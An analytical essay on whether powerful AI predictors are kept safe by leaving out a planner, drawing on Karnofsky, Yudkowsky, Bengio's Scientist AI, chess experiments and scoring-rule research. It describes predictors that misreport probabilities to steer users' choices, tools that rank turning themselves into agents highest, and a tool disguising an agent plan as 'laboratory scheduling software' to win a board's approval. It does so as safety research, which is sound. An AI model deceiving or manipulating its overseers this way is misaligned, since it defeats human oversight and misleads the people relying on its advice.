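# Whether general predictors can be kept safe by withholding a planner

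## The proposal to build a predictor and leave out the planner

A general predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that estimates what is likely to happen or be true across a wide range of subjects. It might give the probability that a drug will pass its trials, that a bridge design will fail in high wind, or that a certain word will come next in a sentence. Some researchers propose to make such systems very capable and to keep them safe by never giving them a planner, the part of a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. People would ask the predictor questions, then decide for themselves what to do.

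The proposal appeals to people because of a common account of why advanced AI could be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the danger to systems that pursue goals. Staying switched on and gaining control of its surroundings help a system reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may end up in conflict with the people who run it. A system without goals would lack that source of conflict. Critics answer that a good enough predictor needs little more to become a goal-pursuing system, and that somebody will add what is missing.

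### Directions and driving

Route-finding software shows the parts on a small scale. When a driver wants to get to the airport, the software uses a map and live traffic reports to estimate how long each stretch of road will take. The component that makes these estimates is a *predictor*, a system that outputs probabilities for events, statements or the next piece of a text, given some context. (The screen may show only "34 minutes", but this figure summarizes a range of more and less likely times.) The driver can also ask how long the trip will take if the car leaves the motorway at the next exit. This is an *action query*, a question about what would follow from a particular action. A *world model* is a predictor that can answer action queries because it estimates how a situation will change after a given action.

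Choosing a route to the airport takes a *planner* as well as predicted travel times. The planner is the procedure that compares the possible routes by their predicted results and selects one according to a goal. If the driver asks for the cheapest route instead of the fastest, the map and the traffic estimates stay the same, but the planner picks a different route.

A phone then displays the route, which the driver can follow or ignore, while a self-driving car steers along it. The self-driving car is an *agent*, a system that selects actions toward a goal and carries them out with little human involvement at each step. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and had logged more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026.

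An agent may have no visible planner and instead follow a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. One kind of program searches through a tree of possible moves before it plays, while a trained neural network can propose a move without searching. A programmer can find and delete the planner in the tree-searching program, but any planning the network does is implicit in the numbers set by training.

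### Karnofsky's two programs

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in May 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a non-profit whose staff expected an AI far more intelligent than people to destroy humanity unless its builders gave it the right goals. He objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, and he gave Google Maps as a counterexample. Google Maps scores possible routes, shows the best one, and leaves the user free to change the settings or ignore the answer. Nothing in it would benefit from deceiving anyone. He called a general AI built this way a tool, and *tool AI* has since been the name for an AI that works out and displays options but leaves people to act on them.

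He described the tool and the agent as two short programs with the same first step. Each calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, giving A, its probable intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also score well.

A year earlier he had written out something close to code for the tool, in a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. In that version, published as part of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the program runs through a fixed list of possible actions. For each action *a*, a prediction function *f* returns the expected outcome, and a utility function *U*, built from what the user has asked for, gives that outcome a score. The program keeps the best action found so far, and at the end it reports

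a* = the action *a* for which *U*( *f*(*a*, *D*) ) is highest.

Replacing "report" with "execute" in the last line turns the tool into an agent. Karnofsky added that only the prediction function would need to do anything that people and computers at the time could not already do.

The same emails contain a still smaller program, which takes the data and one hypothetical action, prints the prediction and stops. It has no utility function and does not compare actions. This bare predictor is easily confused with two larger designs, the tool and the agent. Karnofsky's tool also contains a planner and lacks only the step that acts, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute preferred the term "planning Oracles" in his reply for the institute a month later, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The agent has the predictor, the planner and the step that acts. Proposals to withhold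 the planner therefore leave out more than Karnofsky did. They call for the bare predictor, with a very powerful prediction function inside it.

Karnofsky's main evidence that such a separation is possible for a very intelligent system was ordinary software. Nearly every program he knew of could run as a tool, including ones that people had set up to act. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence by its nature involves considering several actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out. If programmers can isolate the considering and scoring in the code, they can leave out the part that carries out the actions.

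He distinguished a tool from an *oracle*. In the institute's discussions, an oracle was usually an agent confined to a box, with goals of its own and a strong interest in getting out. A tool has no goals, so there is no agent to confine. "Oracle" can also mean any AI restricted to answering questions, however it works internally. In that broader sense, tools and bare predictors are both oracles.

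### Language models: a predictor first, then something more

In 2012 nobody had a general prediction function. The closest thing to one today is the large language model, which developers build in two stages.

The first and broadest stage is *pretraining*. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over an enormous body of text, the network's error falls as it learns grammar, facts, styles of argument, and a good deal about how people behave. The result is a text predictor. To make it write, ordinary software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the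 text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

The second stage is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Developers may show the model sample requests with good answers. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After this stage, the model's probabilities no longer reflect only the text it was first trained on. In an interview with Yoshua Bengio recorded in April 2026, the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin said that the model gives the most probable continuation after the first stage and the kind of response people say they want after the second.

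It is hard to say how far a model that has only been pretrained counts as having goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) holds that a model fitted to human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text. It adds that developers can easily make the model goal-directed through reinforcement learning, training it to follow instructions, or a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Even without these, the model's text often reads like the work of an agent, because the model learned from text written by people, who are agents. Bengio, one of the paper's authors, went further, telling 80,000 Hours that imitating people in pretraining can pass on human drives such as self-preservation.

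Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent current defender of building predictors instead of agents. He won the Turing Award in 2018 and is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit. In a May 2023 blog post, he argued for "AI scientists" that build theories and answer questions. The LessWrong user habryka (2023) reposted it in full in *Yoshua Bengio argues for tool-AI and to ban "executive-AI"* and likened it to the older tool-AI proposals. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is a predictor trained to have no goals of its own. It would estimate whether a statement is true rather than predict what a person would write next.

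### Two meanings of "safe"

People who call a predictor safe may be claiming either of two things.

People who call a predictor without a planner safe may mean that it does no harm on its own initiative, or is *safe in itself*. A route-finder would not be safe in this sense if it misreported traffic to bring about a result nobody had asked for. With large neural networks, the main worry of this kind is *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that a model acquires in training although no designer specified it.

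People who call a predictor safe may instead mean that it is *safe against conversion*, so that nobody can turn it into something that does harm. A route-finder that never misled its users would fail this test if a thief could connect it to the controls of a stolen lorry. Karnofsky touched on this in 2011, when he wrote that Google Maps does not drive a user's car unless the user hooks the car up to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable person.

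Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether a very powerful predictor would be safe in itself, but both thought it would be dangerous in the hands of the wrong user. Tallinn suspected that the prediction function could hide all sorts of side effects, such as acquiring more computing power, while Karnofsky saw it as only a calculation. Karnofsky still called the predictor "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks.

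LawZero's researchers make the same distinction. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that their training method is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the argument covers only harm from the predictor's own misalignment. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of agents that people build on top of one. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what one should do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answer, feeding back what happened, and asking again.

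### The argument in four premises

The objection to relying on a missing planner is about as old as the tool proposal. In May 2011 Tallinn wrote to Karnofsky that such a question-answering system would be unstable, since anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the system for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky, asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, answered "probably though not definitely". LessWrong readers made similar points when his essay appeared the next year. One commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* expected that whoever had the technology for a general tool would also have it for a general agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower. Wiblin put the objection to Bengio again in 2026.

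Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A capable general predictor already holds most of the knowledge that planning needs.
2. Adding a planner to it is cheap.
3. Someone will want to add one.
4. The developer cannot reliably prevent this.

Therefore, withholding the planner gives only weak protection.

Each premise could be false. Premise 1 fails if a predictor is accurate about the world as it runs by itself but poor at action queries. "Cheap" in premise 2 means cheap compared with building the predictor, and the premise fails if searching through possible actions takes so much computation or extra training that hardly anyone could do it. Premise 3 depends on how much people gain by letting the system act as well as advise. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, thinks they gain a great deal, since a traveller wants directions only in order to arrive. Premise 4 depends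 on the word "reliably". A developer can keep a model on its own servers and refuse certain questions, but thieves may steal a copy, and the developer can't stop a rival from training its own predictor. Karnofsky anticipated this problem and wrote that if people were likely to launch unsafe agents in a race for power, the remedy was security measures to stop them.

The conclusion is about whether leaving out the planner protects against someone converting the predictor into one. Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that a predictor is safe in itself. The conclusion also allows that leaving out the planner gives some protection against conversion, though only "weak" protection.

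The defenders answer that their design addresses a different danger, harm from goals that a system picks up in training without anyone choosing them. They add that an honest predictor would still be useful in a world full of agents because it could check the agents' actions before they take effect. They treat the deliberate conversion of a predictor into an agent as a further problem, and propose to address it with *guardrails* (checks that block an output or action when its predicted risk of harm is too high), restricted access, security and law.

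## Whether predicting and planning can be told apart

Leaving out the planner makes a system safer only if the planner is a separate part that developers can remove. Route-finding software has such a part, but a trained neural network may not, and it may plan only when someone asks a certain kind of question. Some critics conclude that "predictor" and "planner" often describe the same machine.

### The search inside an adviser

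Karnofsky's tool and agent both start by working out which action is best, and his critics at the Singularity Institute concentrated on that step. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2012 reply that a general tool would need four parts that nobody yet knew how to build. It would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good action without trying every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs most of the same machinery, and Yudkowsky wrote that "the insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides."

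The third part, the search, is easy to overlook because Karnofsky's sketch runs through a fixed list of actions. Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky said he would build such a program around A*, a standard method that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend first. Faster variants of A* give up the guarantee of finding the best route, so the answer depends on the search method as well as on the goal. For a question like how to cure a disease, no search would come near the best answer, and the plan the user got would depend partly on which plans the program could easily generate.

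Explaining the plan raises a further difficulty. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the claim, so the designers might require that users understand the plan. The tool would then choose its words by their predicted effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the system has only displayed a sentence.

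This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's tool, which contains a planner and uses it to select its reports. It is a weaker objection to the bare predictor, and another of Yudkowsky's examples supports the other side, because it shows that predicting and planning are different tasks, at least for a Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate exactly where any sequence of turns will leave the cube. Researchers still needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Most of the planning remained to be done even though the result of each move could be predicted perfectly.

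### A classifier that plays chess

Learned systems blur the difference more than the cube does. Bengio and colleagues drew the line with a chess example in their 2025 paper: a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities is not, since its training rewards only a good fit to the data. Raymond D, in a comment from *All of Raymond D's Comments + Replies*, objected that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" and it is a chess player, although nothing inside the model has changed. (Raymond D is the forum name of Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency and optimisation.)

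A team at Google had built such a system a year earlier. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games that people had played on the chess website Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, spent 50 milliseconds on each move and estimated the chance of winning. Scoring all 15.3 billion moves would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

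The researchers then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these scores. The largest has 270 million parameters. It receives a position *s* and a move *a*, and returns a probability for each of 128 narrow ranges of win percentage. Training raises the probability of the range that contains Stockfish's score and, to a lesser extent, of neighbouring ranges. The network plays no games during training, so it is never rewarded for winning.

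To get a player out of this, the researchers added one rule:

chosen move = the legal move *a* for which the expected win percentage, Σ *z* · *P*(*z* | *s*, *a*), is highest.

Here *z* is the win percentage that each range represents, and *P* is the network's probability. The program queries the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the top score without examining the opponent's replies.

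The program reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. (A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten of every eleven points.) It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Memorization can't explain much of the puzzle result, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data.

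So Douglas was right that a very good classifier of moves is nearly a very good player. It lacks only a rule that picks the move with the highest score. Adding that rule does more than relabel the classifier, because the rule is a planner, though a tiny one. The network supplies almost all of the skill, but the rule determines what the skill is used for. If the rule picked the lowest score instead, the same network would play to lose.

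The experiment also shows that the network's skill came from Stockfish, which did the planning in advance. Training compressed the results into the network. The word "amortized" in the paper's title means that the heavy computation happens once and the network then reuses it with little further work. Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) warns about this general kind of system, in which training has selected behaviour for its results. An observer who sees little computation going on may underestimate how much search produced the behaviour. Douglas adds that selected behaviour tends to carry over poorly to new situations, whereas a system that works out its actions from predictions can adapt wherever its world model is accurate.

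The network captured only part of Stockfish's planning. In a tournament among the programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711, about 400 points above the network trained on its output. Search during play also improved Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a learned evaluation of positions. It was rated 2418 when it relied on that evaluation alone and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations before each move. A predictor can absorb a good deal of planning, but an explicit planner can still make a chess program much stronger.

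### Predicting people who plan

Ruoss and colleagues trained another version of their network to predict which move Stockfish would choose in a given position. This version gives a probability to each possible move, and the program plays the most likely one without comparing outcomes. Because this network predicts a planner's choices, it also works as a policy.

A language model can produce plans by predicting what people would write. Its training text includes repair manuals, business plans, generals' memoirs and records of chess games, all produced by people working toward goals. To predict the next line of a good engineer's plan, the model needs some grasp of which step makes sense next. A user can therefore describe a problem, write that an experienced engineer set out how to solve it, and let the model continue. The continuation will probably be a plan the user can follow, even though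 the model is only predicting what the engineer would write.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much planning skill a model can pick up from text. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model trained on general text and then on following instructions. Given the moves so far in ordinary chess notation, it played well enough to earn a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. It performed far worse than the specialised network, but its developers had not set out to build a chess engine.

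A prediction of what an expert would do still differs from a calculation of what would work best. Douglas explains the difference with decision transformers, models trained on records of behaviour, such as video games played by other agents. The user specifies a result, such as the player winning, and the model predicts which actions would appear in a record that ends that way. Carrying out those actions produces a "decent" agent with no utility function or explicit reward.

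It can also make bad choices. In one of Raymond D's examples, a player can either take a certain 1 point or gamble on a 1 percent chance of 10 points. The gamble is worth only 0.1 points on average. But if the user asks the model for the action in a game that ended with 10 points, the model predicts the gamble, because every such game contains it. That prediction is correct for games that were won, but anyone who follows it as advice will usually end up with nothing.

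### Words chosen in advance

Language models produce text one token at a time, but interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a network, has found that they sometimes plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit", two candidate rhymes. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for that word, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit", which shows that the planned ending was shaping the words before it.

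Claude 3.5 Haiku had been fine-tuned, so the result leaves open whether this sort of planning comes from learning to predict text or from later training. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. On programming tasks, both versions planned in some cases and improvised in others, and the later training refined planning that was already there. Gemma 2 2B improvised on the rhyming task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family planned more. The more capable ones represented an upcoming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a". But even the large models seldom planned far ahead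 when completing couplets.

These findings count against the idea that a text predictor contains no planning. But the plans span a few words, and each plan's target is a word. A poet picks a rhyme before finishing the line, so doing the same can help a model predict poetry accurately. This is very different from choosing words to change something in a reader's life.

### What the defenders mean by the difference

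Defenders of predictors accept that a capable predictor must understand agents. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can model agents scientifically, including deceptive ones, without being an agent itself. A predictor returns an answer because it fits the evidence, whereas an agent chooses its output for the effects it will have.

The chess program shows how predicting and planning could be told apart in practice. Suppose its owner rewrites the selection rule so that the program plays the move with the lowest score. A network that only predicts would give the same scores as before, and the program would lose. A network that chose its scores to make the program win, and could detect the new rule, would start giving its best moves the lowest scores. The two networks might be impossible to tell apart until the link between output and result changes.

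Bengio (2025), in the November talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, treats agency as a matter of degree. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) An agent in his sense reaches its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents. Causing things is not enough, since rocks and thunderstorms do that too. The laws of physics have zero agency because they favour no outcome. An AI able to defeat people who are trying to stop it would be at the far end of the scale.

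Bengio proposes to score agency by the amount of information needed to pick out the winning policies, and he illustrates this with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a player has to find such a move about 100 times to beat a reasonable opponent, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives the score, roughly 660 bits. Bengio also uses the score to argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals.

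The score explains why both sides can sound right about the chess system. The network with its selection rule would score high because it beats strong opponents, while the network alone only returns numbers and wins no games. On this account, "no planner" is a real property, but it belongs to the model, question and software together, and adding a single line of code can change it.

The criterion is harder to apply when a prediction affects what it predicts. If depositors will read a forecast about their bank, "there will be a run" and "there will be no run" might each come true once published. Accuracy then doesn't determine which forecast to give, and whatever else determines the choice also influences what happens. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* proposes "consequence-blind" oracles, which ignore the effects of their own predictions when choosing what to predict. Bengio and colleagues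 similarly suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

The discussion after Douglas's comment brought the two sides closer together. A defender placed systems on a spectrum according to how they are trained. At one end is a system trained on a company's share price over years of rapid actions, which would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. At the other is a system whose training depends directly on its outputs and never on their effects. Raymond D agreed that there is a spectrum and that Bengio's proposals push toward the safer end. He still thought the paper made the distinction too sharply, and he expected its safeguards to fail once systems became superhuman.

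### Three places where planning can sit

Someone who wants a good chess move from a predictor can get one in three ways, and each puts the planning somewhere else.

The planner can sit in the surrounding software. The network scores one move at a time, and a short program lists the moves, collects the scores and picks the highest-scoring move. The planner is as visible here as in Karnofsky's sketch, and a developer can easily leave it out, but a user who can query the network can write a replacement just as easily.

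A user's question can also turn prediction into planning. If a user gives a language model the moves of a chess game so far and asks how a grandmaster would continue, the model supplies a move that suits the user's goal, even though the developer added no loop or scoring rule. Removing software doesn't prevent this, so the developer would have to make the model refuse some questions. But a request for a plan can look much like a request for information, as when a student asks how engineers usually shut down a reactor.

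The last possibility is that the planning is in the network's weights, its learned parameters. A network trained to predict Stockfish's choices has absorbed the results of Stockfish's planning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares its rhymes with mechanisms that no programmer wrote. A developer can't remove this planning as a separate component, so they have to choose a training method that doesn't produce unwanted planning, or inspect the network afterwards to find it. LawZero's work on training targets planning in the weights and leaves the questions users ask and the software they write to other safeguards.

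## Choosing actions by asking a predictor about them

The chess program built on Google's network needed one short rule to turn scores into moves. A similar rule works outside chess with any predictor that can answer action queries. The user lists some possible actions, asks how likely each outcome is if someone takes each action, weights the outcomes by how much he or she wants them, and picks the action with the highest total:

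a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) · *U*(*o*)

Here *U*(*o*) measures how good the user finds outcome *o*, and "argmax" means the action with the highest sum. *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *o* if someone makes action *a* happen. The "do" is standard notation in the study of cause and effect, and leaving it out can reverse the advice.

### Nine questions and some arithmetic

Suppose a telephone health line gets a call from someone with a chest infection. It can advise the caller to rest at home, take antibiotics at home, or go to hospital. The staff give full recovery a value of 100, lasting lung damage 60 and death 0. They then ask a predictor for the probability of each outcome under each action. With invented numbers, the result might be:

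| Action | Full recovery (100) | Lung damage (60) | Death (0) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at home | 72% | 20% | 8% | 84 |
| Antibiotics at home | 80% | 14% | 6% | 88.4 |
| Go to hospital | 86% | 10% | 4% | 92 |

The total for resting at home is 0.72 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.08 × 0 = 84. Going to the hospital has the highest total, so the health line recommends it.

The predictor supplied nine probabilities without receiving the values 100, 60 and 0. Someone who wanted the caller dead could ask the same nine questions and recommend resting at home. A developer who saw only the questions couldn't tell the two users apart.

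If the user has a single goal that either succeeds or fails, success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The sum is then just the probability of success, so the user needs to ask the predictor only one question per action.

Yoshua Bengio described this shorter version in his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said you can ask an honest predictor "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal in a given context. From the answers "you can actually just produce a policy". Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the old objection that this makes it too easy to turn an oracle into an agent. He asked whether Bengio now intended to do roughly that while keeping some of the original safety properties, and Bengio agreed.

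The leading defender of predictors without goals therefore agrees with his critics that someone can get a policy out of a good predictor by asking it about actions. They still disagree about whether the resulting policy has to be dangerous. LawZero plans to build an agent this way.

Bengio also warned that, because neural networks always make some mistakes, a clever policy trained separately from the predictor could find proposed actions for which the predictor's answer is wrong. The health line has a milder form of this problem. With three options, one overestimate may do no harm, but if the staff compared a million treatments, the top-ranked one might well be a treatment whose benefits the predictor had overestimated.

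A developer could try to block questions about actions, but answering them is among the main reasons to want a predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues' sample questions include "Will this drug effectively treat this pulmonary disease?" and one about whether a policy would cut carbon emissions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a predictor's probabilities to design experiments, which means choosing what to do in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues' formal 2026 paper requires the predictor to answer one kind of question about actions, which is what would follow if people released a particular prediction.

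### Why hospital looks deadly

People admitted to hospital die more often than people who stay at home, mostly because they were sicker to begin with. If the health line had used hospital records without adjusting for this difference, it would have told the caller to stay at home.

Suppose that of 1,000 people with a chest infection, 800 have a mild case and 200 a severe one. Nobody with a mild case dies. Of those with a severe case, 40 percent die if they stay at home and 20 percent die if they go to hospital. Doctors admit 180 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The records show 36 deaths among the 200 people in hospital, or 18 percent, and 8 deaths among the 800 people at home, or 1 percent. But if all 1,000 went to hospital, 40 would die, and if they all stayed at home, 80 would, which gives the 4 and 8 percent in the table.

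The two figures for hospital differ only in the share of severe cases:

*P*(death | hospital) = 0.9 × 20% = 18%

*P*(death | do(hospital)) = 0.2 × 20% = 4%

Learning that someone was admitted to hospital is evidence that they were already very ill, since 90 percent of admitted patients have severe cases. Sending a caller to hospital doesn't change how ill they were beforehand, so the chance that their case is severe stays at the usual 20 percent. Bengio and colleagues apply the same rule to the release of predictions in their 2026 design. Releasing a prediction may change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

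*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a learner can't discover what causes what, however much data it has, unless it makes causal assumptions or acts on the world and observes the results. Reinforcement learning lets a system act and observe, but LawZero's design rules out the kind that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. If the paper is right, a pure predictor could be excellent at forecasting but poor at the questions a planner needs answered. That would cast doubt on the first premise of the argument against withholding planners.

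One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they write that one thing caused another. The critic answered that relying on such assumptions would give you an index of what people already know rather than a scientist.

I think a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar actions settles much of this.

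A predictor's training data can include experiments that other people have run. Bengio and colleagues list medical studies and replicated measurements among the training data they have in mind, and a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatments shows what the treatments do. A predictor trained on such trials can answer action queries about the treatments without ever having acted. Its answers are less reliable for an action nobody has tried, though whoever builds a planner on top of it can try the action and add the result to the next query.

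### Who lists the actions

Like Karnofsky's sketch, the formula needs a ready-made list of actions. The health line's staff thought of only three options, so if the caller needed a different treatment, nobody would ask the predictor about it. Lists also get long quickly, because each added step multiplies the number of possible plans.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a way to search a long list of actions with few questions. The user splits the list in half, asks the predictor what will happen if the action is chosen from each half, keeps the better half and repeats. A list of a million actions needs about 20 comparisons. Someone deciding on lunch, for example, could choose a cuisine first, then a restaurant, then a dish.

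The user needs few comparisons because the predictors do much of the searching. To say correctly what will happen if the user chooses from a half with 500,000 actions in it, a predictor has to foresee which of them the user will take. Hudson's proof assumes predictors that can do this, since they know the true probabilities for every action. Hudson also describes a version with only one comparison, in which the user more or less asks the predictor for the plan. The user asks which action he or she will end up choosing, then compares that action with all the others together.

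### When accuracy pays for bad advice

So far we have assumed that the predictor always gives its best estimate. Whether training produces such a predictor depends partly on what the training rewards. A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters expect the highest score when they report their true beliefs. Such rules work well for tomorrow's weather, which the forecast doesn't affect, but they can fail when someone uses the forecast to choose an action.

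Hudson retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The user takes whichever action the forecaster says is more likely to succeed, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what then happens. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the user takes B and never tries A, so the lie goes undetected. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56, because B's result is easier to predict.

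Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. In one case, the best action is equally likely to lead to any of several outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. Under a standard quadratic score, with ten possible outcomes, an honest expert expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for the bad action.

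They prove that the problem goes beyond these two scores. If a reward always makes it best for the expert to recommend the right action, then it can strictly reward him for truthfully reporting only one thing about that action's outcome, its expected utility (the weighted total in the health line's table). It can't also reward him for getting the chance of a particular outcome right. The rewards that work give or sell the expert shares in the result, each paying, say, a dollar for every unit of utility the user obtains. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals the expected utility.

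Although this is a sensible way to pay a consultant, it rewards the predictor for bringing about what the user wants, which is how developers train agents. That makes it an awkward way to train a predictor that is supposed to have no goals. Hudson adds the practical objection that the user has to write down a utility function, which is hard to do well in general settings.

Another remedy, from Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues, is to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. If an action with a 1 percent chance is taken, the forecaster's score for it is multiplied by a hundred. The forecaster can then no longer hide a lie about an action by steering the user away from it. But the user must be willing to take every action on the list occasionally, including terrible ones.

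Hudson proposes making predictors compete. Each receives its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the user toward an easily predicted action, because this raises every predictor's accuracy score equally. In the example with A and B, suppose a second predictor honestly gives A a 50 percent chance and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The user takes A, and the predictor that claimed 20 percent has an expected accuracy score 0.22 lower than its rival's. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can reward honesty and still let the user always take the best action.

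The proof assumes that the competing predictors all have the same information, and Hudson has tested the method only in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training was designed to reward models for influencing the user's choice of action. Without competition, the models got better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the user took, but their predictions for actions in general got worse after an early improvement. The user's results soon stopped improving without competition but kept improving with it.

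*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the problem more formally, as one that arises when the user always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action. Bengio and colleagues avoid that situation when training LawZero's predictor. It learns from a fixed set of past data, and developers may not select a version of it for the effects of its answers. Hudson's experiments give this approach some support. Models that had already learned to steer did so less after training that cut the link between their predictions and the user's choice, although competition between two differing predictions reduced steering faster and by more.

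Hudson still sees ways steering could arise. A model might learn to search for the answer that will score best, or companies might keep whichever models have the best record after deployment. A predictor that had acquired a goal in training would have a further reason to mislead, like the human experts in Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), who care which decision the user makes.

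These are reasons to doubt a badly trained predictor's answers. They should do little to reassure someone worried about conversion, because the better LawZero's training works, the more reliable the predictor becomes as a component of someone else's planner.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

A user who is tired of listing actions may ask for the best plan instead. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that this is risky even if the system only gives advice. The best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the user's resources, including the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. Armstrong adds that the plan might do this indirectly, by creating an agent as a side effect or by getting people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice. The critic of Scientist AI raises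 the same worry about asking how to cure cancer, since the answer could include building an agent.

Suppose a medical charity asks such a tool how to cure a disease within ten years. The tool estimates a 10 percent chance of success from funding more laboratories, 15 percent from screening existing drugs, and 40 percent from building an agent to run the research. It ranks building the agent first, but the charity's board rejects that option and chooses to screen existing drugs.

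Armstrong's claim about the ranking still holds when the board refuses, but the best plan won't happen unless somebody carries it out. A board that can recognise such plans and is willing to accept a lower chance of success can choose not to carry them out.

The board may find it harder to recognise agents if the tool chooses its reports by their effects. Suppose an agent would succeed 40 percent of the time if approved, and the board would approve it 5 percent of the time if it were described openly but 90 percent of the time if it were called "laboratory scheduling software". A tool that ranks plans by what would happen if people carried them out would give both versions the same score. A tool that ranks *reports* by what would happen after people read them would give the open version a 2 percent chance of success and the disguised version 36 percent. The second tool would rank the disguised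 version higher because the board usually refuses agents it recognises.

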